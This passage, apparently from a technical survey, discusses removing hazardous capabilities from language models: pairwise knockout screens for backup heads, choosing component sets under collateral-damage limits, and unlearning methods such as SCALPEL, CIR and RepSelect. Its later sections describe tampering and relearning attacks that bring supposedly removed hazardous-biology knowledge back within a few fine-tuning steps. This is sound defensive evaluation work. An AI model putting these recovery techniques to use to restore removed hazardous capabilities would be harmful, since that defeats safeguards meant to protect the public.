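A model with 1,024 attention heads has 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs of heads. With 100 questions on each of ten tasks, testing every pair takes about 524 million answers, compared with about one million for knocking out each head alone. Knocking out every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time would take a similar number of answers to testing the pairs of heads. There are too many pairs of neurons to test (about 105 billion), and too many groups of three heads (178 million).

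Testing more pairs also produces more false alarms. If chance shifts each of the three damage figures by about 3 points, it shifts the interaction by about 5. Among half a million pairs that don't interact, the largest apparent interaction would then be around 25 points. Any pair a screen finds needs a second test on new questions.

Geneticists avoid most of the cost by choosing likely pairs in advance. Human cells have well over 100 million pairs of genes, but the screens described above tested a few hundred each, mostly paralogs. Networks have no family tree, so a researcher needs another sign that two components might do the same job:

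- **Similar activity:** heads that are active together may do related work. Gong and colleagues found that this picked out the known backups in GPT-2 small almost as well as their own method, but knocking out its top eight heads reproduced the effect of removing the real backups much less well.
- **Connections in the weights:** Ahmad and colleagues compared what the main neurons write into the residual stream with what each later component reads from it. The closer the match, the more strongly the component tended to respond, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across 81 components.
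- **Shared information:** *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks heads by how far their activity carries overlapping or complementary information. Knocking out the most complementary heads did the most damage. Looking for backups among the heads with the most overlap would be a natural next step, but it is only a proposal.

### Knocking out the suspects first

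A developer who already knows which components perform a capability does not need to test every pair. Gong and colleagues start with a known set $S$, such as the three name movers. They measure each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ already gone, and rank the heads by how much their importance grows:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \; - \; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}$$

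If the effect is a loss of accuracy, this equals the interaction between $u$ and the whole set $S$, so it detects a head that compensates only when all three name movers are missing. Tests of pairs would miss such a head. Gong and colleagues measure the change in the model's whole range of predictions instead of its accuracy, so their method needs no labelled answers. For 1,024 heads, it takes about 2,000 runs through the test texts, or half that if the single knockouts are already done.

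They tested how well this ranking separates the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small from the other heads. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

| How the heads were ranked | Score |
|---|---|
| Single knockout in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect after the name movers are gone | 0.76 |
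| Growth in effect | 0.94 |
| Growth in effect, with three unrelated heads removed instead | 0.40 |

The low scores in the intact model arise because a backup that does nothing until it is needed looks exactly like a useless head. No measurement of single components in the intact model can separate the two, so a shortlist based on gradients is likely to leave out backups. The problem also affects activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from another text. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect measured by patching also includes interactions with other components, so some components seem to have no effect and others seem more important than they are.

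Outside this well-studied circuit, the evidence for ranking by growth is weaker. In 12 further tests on GPT-2 small, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In all eight of the other models tested, the heads selected by the ranking completed a known circuit better than random heads did. In five of the eight, they also did better than the obvious alternative, the model's next strongest induction heads.

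The greedy search that Bair and colleagues used as a comparison is similar, because it retests the remaining heads after each removal. Removing the heads it chose damaged rhyming more than removing the five that mattered most in single knockouts. Backups that appeared only after the first removals may explain some of the difference.

### Group tests, sparse recovery and Shapley values

When there are no specific components to suspect of backing each other up, a group test can check with little computation whether any interact. MacLeod and colleagues suggest knocking out a whole set of similar heads and comparing the damage with the sum of the damage from the single knockouts. If the two differ, some of the heads interact, though the test does not identify which. If they match, either the heads do not interact or their interactions cancel out. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026)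 describes a variant that finds groups of strongly connected heads and then compares the effect of removing a whole group with that of removing parts of it.

Group tests could also cover every pair, although this is only a proposal. A researcher could divide 1,024 heads into 32 groups of 32, then knock out each group and each of the 496 combinations of two groups. Every pair of heads would be missing together in at least one of these 528 runs, and only the combinations that did unexpected damage would need a closer look. However, each combination removes 64 heads, which may ruin the model even if none of them back each other up.

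Sparse recovery, which Bair and colleagues used under the assumption that the effects of heads add up, can in principle include interactions. The equation for the score of each run then gains a term for every pair:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_i x_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} x_{ij} z_i z_j$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if head $i$ is off, and $x_{ij}$ is the interaction between heads $i$ and $j$. If nearly all the interactions are zero, finding the rest should take far fewer runs than there are pairs. SPEX and ProxySPEX are published algorithms that use this sparsity to find interactions in language models, chiefly between parts of the input. But both heads in each pair that matters must still be off together in at least one run. With 20 of 1,024 heads off at random, any given pair is off together in about one run in 2,800. At that setting, even the largest of Bair and colleagues' searches, with 300 runs, would miss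 about nine tenths of all pairs.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the joint damage among the components. A component's value is the damage that its removal adds, averaged over every order in which the components could be removed. In the example with losses of 2, 3 and 45 points, removing $A$ first adds 2 points of damage and removing it after $B$ adds 42, so its value is 22. The value of $B$ is 23, the average of 3 and 43. Both components now look important, although single knockouts had made them look dispensable. Gong and colleagues cite Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that applies this idea to neurons by averaging over many sets of missing components.

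A Shapley value cannot show why a component matters. A component whose removal always lowers performance by 22 points gets the same value as $A$, whose removal lowers it by 2 points as long as $B$ is there. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) instead gives each pair separate scores for overlap and for cooperation. It tested all 45 pairs of ten heads in GPT-2's name circuit. Three heads, including two of the name movers, hardly mattered alone but mattered a good deal in pairs.

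### Joint knockouts in other networks

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports mostly the opposite of synthetic lethality in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. Kendiukhov knocked out learned features in pairs and triplets, mostly from the same biological pathway, and measured how later features changed. A typical pair had 74% of the effect expected from adding the single knockouts, and a typical triplet had about 59%. Only seven of the 5,000 measured triplet effects were clearly larger than the sum.

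Geneformer may still have backups. The experiment tested only 20 pairs and eight triplets drawn from more than 4,000 features, and it measured activity inside the network instead of performance on a task. Two features may also each change a later feature about as much as it can change, in which case their joint effect must be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a sign of spare capacity in such a model. Removing the attention heads that best matched known gene regulation did not affect its predictions, while removing 20 random heads made them slightly worse.

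An exhaustive search is possible when each test takes little computation. The worm *C. elegans* has a nervous system so small that biologists have mapped all its connections. Towlson and Barabási used the map to calculate how many muscles the worm could still control independently after losing any two of 279 neurons. Losing 5,428 of the 38,781 pairs reduced control, but nearly all of those pairs contained a neuron that was essential on its own. Only 57 pairs consisted of neurons that the worm could lose individually but not together. Among 3.6 million triplets, 46 had an effect that no single neuron or pair within them could explain.

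Some of these pairs share spare capacity, rather than one acting as a backup for the other. Two muscles near the tail receive signals from four neurons, which probably carry three independent signals. Losing either VA09 or VA10 leaves two signals, enough to control both muscles separately, but losing both neurons leaves only one. These are predictions from a wiring diagram, but real worms show the same kind of effect. Destroying two classes of neuron, AVA and AVD, stops a worm from moving backwards, while destroying either class alone does not.

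For language models, nobody appears to have published a full double-knockout screen aimed at removing a capability. The published joint knockouts cover small selections, such as the 45 pairs in GPT-2's name circuit. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, tests selected pairs of heads and groups of six and ten. Nobody will know how often the components behind a dangerous capability have backups until someone runs a larger screen.

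## Choosing what to remove when components interact

When components interact, the value of deleting one depends on which others are already gone. After the single and double knockouts, a developer therefore has to choose the whole set of components to delete together. Deleting the ones with the largest specificity gaps would be enough if their effects added up.

Let $S$ be that set, $T(S)$ the damage its removal does to the target capability, and $R(S)$ the damage it does to the retained capabilities. The best choice solves

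$$\max_S \; T(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(S) < L$$

where $L$ is the limit on collateral damage. Nobody can test every possible set, so both quantities have to come from single effects and pair interactions:

$$T(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} t_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} t_{ij}, \qquad R(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} r_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} r_{ij}$$

Here $t_i$ is the damage to the target from removing component $i$ alone, $t_{ij}$ is the interaction between $i$ and $j$, and $r_i$ and $r_{ij}$ are the corresponding quantities for the retained capabilities. The approximation ignores interactions among three or more components. Limiting the damage to each retained task separately is safer than limiting only the average damage. Engineers solve similar problems when they compress networks, but using this one to remove a capability is only a proposal.

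### A worked example

Suppose a screen finds four components that matter to the target capability, and damage to the retained capabilities must stay under 4 percentage points. The numbers are invented.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the target | 20 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Damage to retained capabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three pairs of components interact. For the target capability, b and c have an interaction of +35, so each compensates for the loss of the other. Removing only one of them has almost no effect on the target, so they have to be removed together.

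Components a and d have an interaction of −15 for the target, which is consistent with their working in sequence on one pathway. Once a is gone, removing d adds only 3 points to the drop in the target capability, so the developer can restore d without weakening the removal much.

Components a and b have an interaction of +12 on the retained capabilities. Each is safe to remove alone, but removing both reduces performance on those capabilities by 14 points, far over the limit. Removing such a pair together is therefore unacceptable, however useful each component is as a target.

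If we rank components by their single effects, we select a, d and c and stop, because a fourth would bring the predicted retained damage to 4.

| Set removed | Target damage predicted from single effects | Target damage with interactions | Retained damage | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, d | 41 | 26 | 3 | Yes |
| b, c | 5 | 40 | 2 | Yes |
| b, c, d | 23 | 58 | 3 | Yes |
| a, b, c | 25 | 60 | 15 | No |
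| a, b, c, d | 43 | 63 | 16 | No |

Choosing components by the ranking removes 26 points instead of the predicted 41. The best allowed set is b, c and d, which removes 58 points and leaves out the component with the largest individual effect.

### Searching for the best set

Four components form only 16 sets, so a developer can check them all. *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization* (2026) does this for whole transformer blocks to find the ones whose removal harms the model least. It scores each combination by adding up the effects of single blocks and pairs, which requires no further runs of the model. Even so, checking all 29 billion ways to remove eight of the 80 blocks in Llama-3.3-70B took about two days, and there are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five of 1,024 attention heads. When there are too many combinations to check, the paper uses general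 solvers that search for good combinations without checking them all.

Biologists have a related problem when they want to block a reaction in a cell's metabolism. *Computing knock out strategies in metabolic networks* (2008) starts from a list of the minimal groups of reactions that can work together, and looks for the smallest sets of reactions to block that would disable every group containing the target. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016) calls such a set a hitting set, because it contains at least one reaction from each of those groups. If a cell has two routes, one using reactions 1 and 2 and the other using reactions 3 and 4, blocking 1 and 3 closes both, but blocking 1 and 2 leaves the second open. The same approach would suit a language model if anyone had a complete list of the routes by which it performs a capability.

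Without such a list, the practical choice is a greedy search that repeats the screen after every cut:

1. Remove each remaining component in turn from the current model, and measure the added damage to the target and to the retained tasks.
2. Delete the component that adds the most target damage while keeping retained damage under the limit.
3. Repeat until no useful cut fits.
4. Put the deleted components back one at a time. If the target hardly recovers when one returns, leave that component in the model.
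5. Try exchanging a deleted component for one still in the model, and keep any exchange that helps.

Compression researchers already use versions of the first three steps. In *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), the penalty for removing a unit depends on which units have already been removed, so the ranking changes as the search proceeds. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes attention heads in rounds, choosing those whose removal raises perplexity least. Removing several heads per round saves time. Suppose 20 of 1,024 heads were removed one at a time, and every remaining head was tested before each removal on 100 questions from each of ten tasks. The model would have to produce about 20 million answers.

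Repeating the screen may not give the best result. In the worked example, a greedy search deletes a first because deleting it alone does the most target damage. The search then can't delete b, since losing both would exceed the limit, so it ends with a, c and d deleted. Restoring any one of them only reduces target damage, by 3 to 5 points, but deleting b instead of a raises it from 26 to 58. A search that considers pairs from the start also works, because deleting b and c together does more target damage than deleting any other allowed pair.

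The restoration step can also catch cuts that work against each other. *Improved Network Performance via Antagonism* (2010) describes how a damaged metabolic network can perform better after further knockouts, which is called synthetic rescue. Something similar could happen in a language model if a developer deleted a head that had been suppressing the right answer. Restoring that head would make the removal more effective.

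### Estimating interactions from curvature

Testing every pair of weights is impossible, but the curvature of the loss near its minimum, where the slope is zero, gives an estimate. If $w_i$ is a weight and $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights $i$ and $j$, setting all the weights in $S$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(S) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S} H_{ii}w_i^2 + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} H_{ij}w_iw_j$$

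The interaction between two weights is therefore $H_{ij}w_iw_j$. Suppose $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = -0.4$, $H_{11} = H_{22} = 2$ and $H_{12} = 1.5$. Removing the first weight raises the loss by 0.25, and removing the second raises it by 0.16. The interaction is −0.30, so removing both raises the loss by only 0.11, less than removing either one alone, because the two weights largely cancel each other.

Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, ignores the interaction terms. Optimal Brain Surgeon, from 1992, uses them to adjust the remaining weights after each deletion but still selects one weight at a time. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) selects the whole set together. Its search starts with a set of mostly the smallest weights, then swaps some for weights outside the set whenever doing so lowers the estimated loss by enough.

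The benefit of choosing weights jointly depended on the network and on how many weights were deleted. In a small classifier of handwritten digits with 98% of its weights deleted, joint choice left accuracy at 66.6%, compared with 34.6% for a method that scored each weight separately. With half the weights deleted, the two methods did equally well. In MobileNet, a larger image classifier, joint choice made little difference, and most of the gain came from adjusting the remaining weights. The pruning of harmful answers described earlier deleted only about 0.001% of a model's weights, so these results are weak evidence that pair terms would improve it.

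Using the formula to remove a capability requires one change. Training minimises the average loss over all its text, so the slope on hazardous biology alone need not be zero. If $g_i$ is that slope for weight $i$, the single effect on the target becomes

$$t_i \approx -g_iw_i + \frac{1}{2}H_{ii}w_i^2$$

The interaction term stays the same, with $H$ calculated on target text. A second calculation on retained text would give $r_i$ and $r_{ij}$. Nobody appears to have tested this combination for removing a capability from a language model.

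One obstacle is the size of $H$, which has about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 8 billion weights. The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon avoids storing the full matrix by estimating it from the gradients on a sample of training examples. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) extends the approach to larger networks by working on one block of weights at a time.

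Accuracy is a harder problem, because the formula holds only for small changes, and deleting an important weight is a large change. Backup components may also have little effect on the curvature of the intact model. Like gradients, curvature can therefore help identify which pairs to test, but it cannot replace the knockouts.

### Editing parts of a component

If two abilities depend on the same components, removing whole components cannot separate them. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how much this sharing matters. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia with a method that steers biology knowledge into a few designated weights. They varied the share of training that used this method, so biology overlapped with other subjects more in some models than in others.

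The researchers then made every model forget biology with the same three unlearning methods, which retrain a model to lose selected knowledge. For an equal rise in loss on biology, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage on other subjects in the least entangled models as in the most entangled one. The third did about three quarters as much, a difference within the margin of error. The training may have changed more than the overlap, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

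One way to edit inside shared components is to change a weight matrix in only a few directions. *SCALPEL* (January 2026) adds a small correction to each attention and MLP matrix in Llama-3.2-1B:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so with $r = 2$ the correction responds to only two directions of the input. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, it has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 4.2 million. Training reduces the difference between the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, such as "bonjour" and "adios" as translations of "hello". A penalty keeps the correction's output small on ordinary text.

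The table shows six of the 24 abilities that *SCALPEL* tried to remove. Before removal, perplexity was 11.12, and average accuracy on a separate set of questions covering all 24 abilities was 49.7%.

| Ability | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Average on all abilities after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% | 0% | 11.11 | 51.6% |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.21 | 48.0% |
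| Translation | 82.5% | 57.5% | 11.05 | 51.3% |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.04 | 51.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% | 24.1% | 17.18 | 42.6% |
| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 50.60 | 41.5% |

*SCALPEL* attributes the sharp rise in perplexity after the removal of language generation to the broad machinery that this ability shares with others.

The evidence that the method removed the capability is weaker than the evidence that it did little damage to other capabilities. Each test set had only about 20 to 40 questions, so the drop in translation performance amounts to roughly ten answers. The training also directly targets the preference for a right answer over a wrong one, and none of these tests measured whether retraining could restore that preference.

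*SCALPEL* also compared its edits with adding noise to whole components. On the task of predicting which person receives something, its edit lowered accuracy by 43 points and left perplexity at 11.2. Adding noise to the ten components that causal tracing ranked highest lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104. Some of the difference must come from the training, since *SCALPEL* penalises harm to ordinary text and adding noise involves no such penalty.

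### Removing what facts have in common

An unlearning update can damage unrelated facts because the model represents them similarly to the fact being removed. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this in a small Llama model. An update to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the target fact.

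A training update for one fact also affects other facts with similar activations. If $a$ is the vector of activations entering a weight matrix and $g$ is the gradient at its output, the update is proportional to $ga^\top$. Its effect on an input with activations $x$ is proportional to the dot product $a \cdot x$. Suppose the activations are $(10, 1, 0)$ for the Paris fact and $(10, 0, 1)$ for the Madrid fact. The large first entry represents what they share, such as a question about capitals. The dot product is 101 for Paris with itself and 100 for Paris with Madrid, so an update for Paris affects Madrid almost as much.

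Setting the first entry to zero before calculating the update leaves $(0, 1, 0)$, which has an effect of 1 on Paris and 0 on Madrid. The update is now much weaker, so it needs a larger step, but that step no longer affects Madrid.

Real models do not keep shared information in a single entry, so Sondej and Yang look for shared directions. They subtract the part of each activation that lies along the average activation, then the parts along the $k$ directions in which activations vary most:

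$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a' \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

Here $a'$ is the activation after the first subtraction, and the $v_i$ are those directions, known as principal components. The method removes 24 of them from the activations and, in the same way, 36 from the gradients. Sondej and Yang also tried zeroing individual entries, which worked less well because a single entry can help represent both the target fact and something unrelated.

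Sondej and Yang used the method to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B, stopping when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then retrained the model on other facts from the same field to see whether the removed ones came back. They report that the lasting fall in biology accuracy was 80 times as large as with the best competing method, even though they let the competitors raise the loss by 3%. Accuracy on a four-option test can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches guessing, so the best competitor's lasting fall must have been less than one point, and the ratio is large mainly because the older methods hardly worked.

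Across 50 unlearning runs, forgetting that happened before general loss had risen by 0.1% survived retraining, while later forgetting was usually reversible. A strict limit $L$ on collateral damage may therefore make a removal more durable as well as less harmful, at least for this kind of edit.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) developed the method further in *RepSelect*. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the 50 strongest directions in the activations for hazardous biology text also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text. Ordinary unlearning methods and an attacker's retraining both concentrated changes in these directions, which helps explain why retraining undoes ordinary unlearning so easily.

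*RepSelect* weakens the strongest directions instead of deleting them. It multiplies direction $i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of that direction and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the strength of the weakest of the 512 directions it adjusts. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its size.

In all 15 combinations of three models and five data sets, the method produced a lasting drop in the probability of the unwanted answers that was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five older methods. MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original. The method worked better on knowledge than on tendencies. For hazardous biology in the Llama model, the probability of the right answer was 1.7% after unlearning and 3.3% after retraining. For answers that encourage cruelty to animals, the lasting drop was about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point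 out that this compounds to a 99.9% drop over a particular 50-token answer, although a model can express the same tendency in many other answers.

They now recommend a version that finds the directions on retained text and divides by their variance on that text. This approximates a continuous form of the selection problem, which is to find the update that causes the most forgetting for a given change in behaviour on retained text. Their main experiments used the earlier version.

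### Does knowing the location help?

All these methods for choosing components assume that knowing where a network stores something helps to remove it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) question this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", until the model no longer predicts "Seattle". It then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the prediction returns.

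They next edited the MLP weights in one layer to make the model give a false answer, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. Edits worked better in some layers than in others, regardless of where tracing placed the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Editing worked almost everywhere, which left little variation to explain, but this can be at most part of the reason. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by zeroing activations, which is closer to a knockout, gave similar results.

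Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute to the residual stream. If so, their experiment shows where a developer can change an answer, but removing the fact may require editing other layers. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) similarly separates the MLP layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract the answer, and argues for editing the lookup layers. If the fact still enters the residual stream, an attacker may find another way to extract it.

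A fair test requires knowing in advance where the information is. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created such a test by training models on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods to three of the groups and checked which weights changed.

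Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it changed a randomly chosen storage weight more than a randomly chosen other weight, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. When unlearning e-mail addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915. It suppressed the addresses about as well and did less damage to general ability, and the model leaked the fewest addresses after retraining on other people's details. For phone and driving licence numbers, however, the best existing method resisted retraining equally well.

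These results largely reconcile the two positions. Boglioni and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) which, like the study by Hase and colleagues, found that the success of unlearning did not depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods selected. Those methods may have selected the wrong weights, since knowing the correct ones did help in *LACUNA*.

Planted details may be easier to remove than knowledge a model acquired in ordinary training, which could be spread across far more of the network. Sondej and colleagues avoided planted knowledge in their tests because it can make unlearning look more durable than it is. For naturally acquired knowledge, there is no known correct set of components to check against, so a developer has to compare candidate sets by removing each one and trying to train the capability back.

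## Checking that the removal was specific and that it lasts

A low score on the target test doesn't show whether deleting a set of components broke anything else, or whether the target capability is gone or only hidden. To find out, a developer needs to test the retained capabilities and try to bring the removed one back.

### Testing close to the target and far from it

Removing a capability tends to do the most damage to whatever the network represents most similarly. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the closer a retained example was to the removed data in the model's internal representations, the more the model's answer changed. The final tests therefore need new questions on the same mix of close and distant subjects as the screen, including ordinary virology and microbiology. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts damage into three layers, one of which is damage to held-out passages close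 in meaning to the removed text.

An average over many subjects can hide damage to one of them. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If accuracy on virology fell from 80% to chance level and nothing else changed, the average over subjects would fall by less than one percentage point.

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a published version of the model Zephyr-7B. Its makers had tried to remove hazardous biology with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which retrains a few layers so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations. Ko and colleagues took keywords from the removal data, had a language model write harmless questions about them, and discarded any that the removal data could answer. A second model graded the answers to the remaining 105 questions from 1 to 10.

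| Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| ARC-easy (science) | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (written answers, out of 10) | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Harmless questions near the target (out of 10) | 7.8 | 4.5 |

After the removal, 45.7% of the model's answers to questions near the target got the lowest grade, up from none before. That grade usually meant the answer was incomplete or gibberish. The model could no longer explain coherently how virology relates to other sciences.

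Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for additional harmless questions that the edited model would fail. On the questions this search found, 98.7% of the edited model's answers got the lowest grade. Because the search kept only questions that had produced such failures, the figure shows that they exist but not that they are common.

Repairing the damage caused by a removal can bring back the removed capability. In a model edited with a different method, further training on the questions it had failed restored most of the answers on topics close to the target. The same training also raised the share of harmful responses from zero to 10% with one training objective and to 90% with another.

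After the removal, a model can also fail a harmless question because of the text around it. *RA²* (2026) puts a hazardous biology question before one on abstract algebra and scores only the algebra answer. Another of its tests includes "SARS-CoV-2" among the wrong options for a question about scars. A model that stops working whenever a hazardous term appears could do well on ordinary MMLU but fail both of these tests.

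### Free writing, perplexity and random cuts

Multiple-choice scores can stay fairly high in a model that can hardly write. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of them, gradient difference, trains a model to predict hazardous text badly and other text well. It lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 64% to 52%, but its score on MT-Bench, which grades written answers, fell from 7.8 to 1.3 out of 10.

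Perplexity is useful when a developer measures it on human-written text, but it can mislead when measured on the model's own output. *ReLearn* (2025) points out that repetitive, useless output can have low perplexity, since a model that keeps repeating a word also assigns each repetition a high probability.

The developer can also use matched random cuts, the controls from the screen, to measure how much of the final damage comes from the choice of components. Suppose the chosen cut lowers the score on ordinary biology by 6 points. If random cuts lower it by 1 point on average, the other 5 points come from the choice, and the developer should look for shared components in the removed set. If random cuts also lower it by 6 points, the choice may be fine and the cut too large.

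### How a relearning test works

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. A procedure $U$ has removed the answer $Y$ to a question from the weights $\theta$ only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true date had been 1949, the edited weights should not differ in any predictable way.

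Nobody can compute whether a removal will last in a real model, so researchers retrain the edited model briefly and see what comes back. In an early test, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained a Llama model on Harry Potter text, made it unlearn the text, and then retrained it on passages that never mention Hermione Granger. The model produced her name again in more than 70% of tests when the unlearning had been light. Recovery was harder after more unlearning.

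Deeb and Roger turned the idea into a protocol:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the removal method to all of them.
3. Retrain the edited model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the other fifth.
5. Give the original model the same retraining and test, for comparison.

They retrained on 628 facts for up to six passes and tested on 157, then repeated this with a second split. With so few questions, chance can shift the result by up to about 5.5 points. They report the outcome as

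$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the edited model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For knowledge from ordinary training, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, provided they reduced accuracy on retained tasks by no more than 5%. Correct guesses inflate this ratio. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% means a score of about 62%. The margin above the 25% expected from chance is then 81% of the original model's margin.

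Two controls support the test. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after retraining on the rest, so retraining taught it little about them. Deeb and Roger also trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge was certainly still present. Suppression lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

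The results also support the suspicion that planted facts are easier to remove. For birthdays that Deeb and Roger added to a model by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three methods, not far above chance.

The protocol does not extend easily to skills. A developer can split event dates into independent facts, but programming exercises all draw on the same ability, so a model trained on some of them also gets better at the rest.

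### Results for eight unlearning methods

Che and colleagues retrained their edited models for at most 16 steps on no more than 128 examples. They also tried other kinds of tampering, such as pruning weights and disturbing activations. The table shows five of the eight methods. The MMLU and MT-Bench scores are from before any tampering.

| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | After the most effective tampering | MMLU | MT-Bench |
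|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

Every method that preserved general ability lost more than 30 points of its effect. For six of the eight methods, a single retraining step brought back more than 25 points. Only TAR, which trains a model to withstand later tampering, resisted retraining, but the TAR model could barely write. It may have resisted only because the network was too damaged to recover quickly.

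Such short tests measure how much retraining it takes to bring a capability back, while the longer retraining in Deeb and Roger's protocol is used to detect anything that is left. Very fast recovery is convincing evidence on its own that the capability was not fully removed. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a result by Łucki and colleagues in which retraining on five harmless examples raised an RMU model's score on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. The model can't have learned the answers from the retraining, because five examples can't contain the answers to the benchmark's more than 1,200 questions.

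### Comparing with a model that never had the capability

Retraining on more data can teach the model what the test is supposed to detect. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, existed. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, and its accuracy on questions about others rose significantly. The model had never known anything about these people, so the questions must share patterns that give away some answers. Without this control, a researcher could have mistaken the gain for recovered knowledge.

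The test can also miss knowledge the network still has, because a capability that doesn't return after retraining in one format may return after retraining in another. Feng and colleagues found that recovery tended to take fewer examples when the retraining text had the same format as the text used for unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise attributes recovery more to similarity of form than to similarity of topic.

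If the retraining data include the removed facts, every model will learn them eventually, so only the difference in speed is informative. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) plots these learning curves for a Llama 2 model and uses a model retrained without the data as the baseline. Models edited with several older methods recovered quickly. The paper's own method slowed recovery but did not match the baseline.

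Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use a never-trained model to look for leftover knowledge without any retraining. They copy the edited model's activations at one layer into the original model and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. They then do the same with activations from a model that never saw the data:

$$\text{share erased at a layer} = \frac{\text{fall with the edited model's activations}}{\text{fall with the never-trained model's activations}}$$

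If the original model can still produce the answer from the edited model's activations, those activations must still contain the information. If the falls are 0.5 and 2.0, the removal erased a quarter of the information in that layer.

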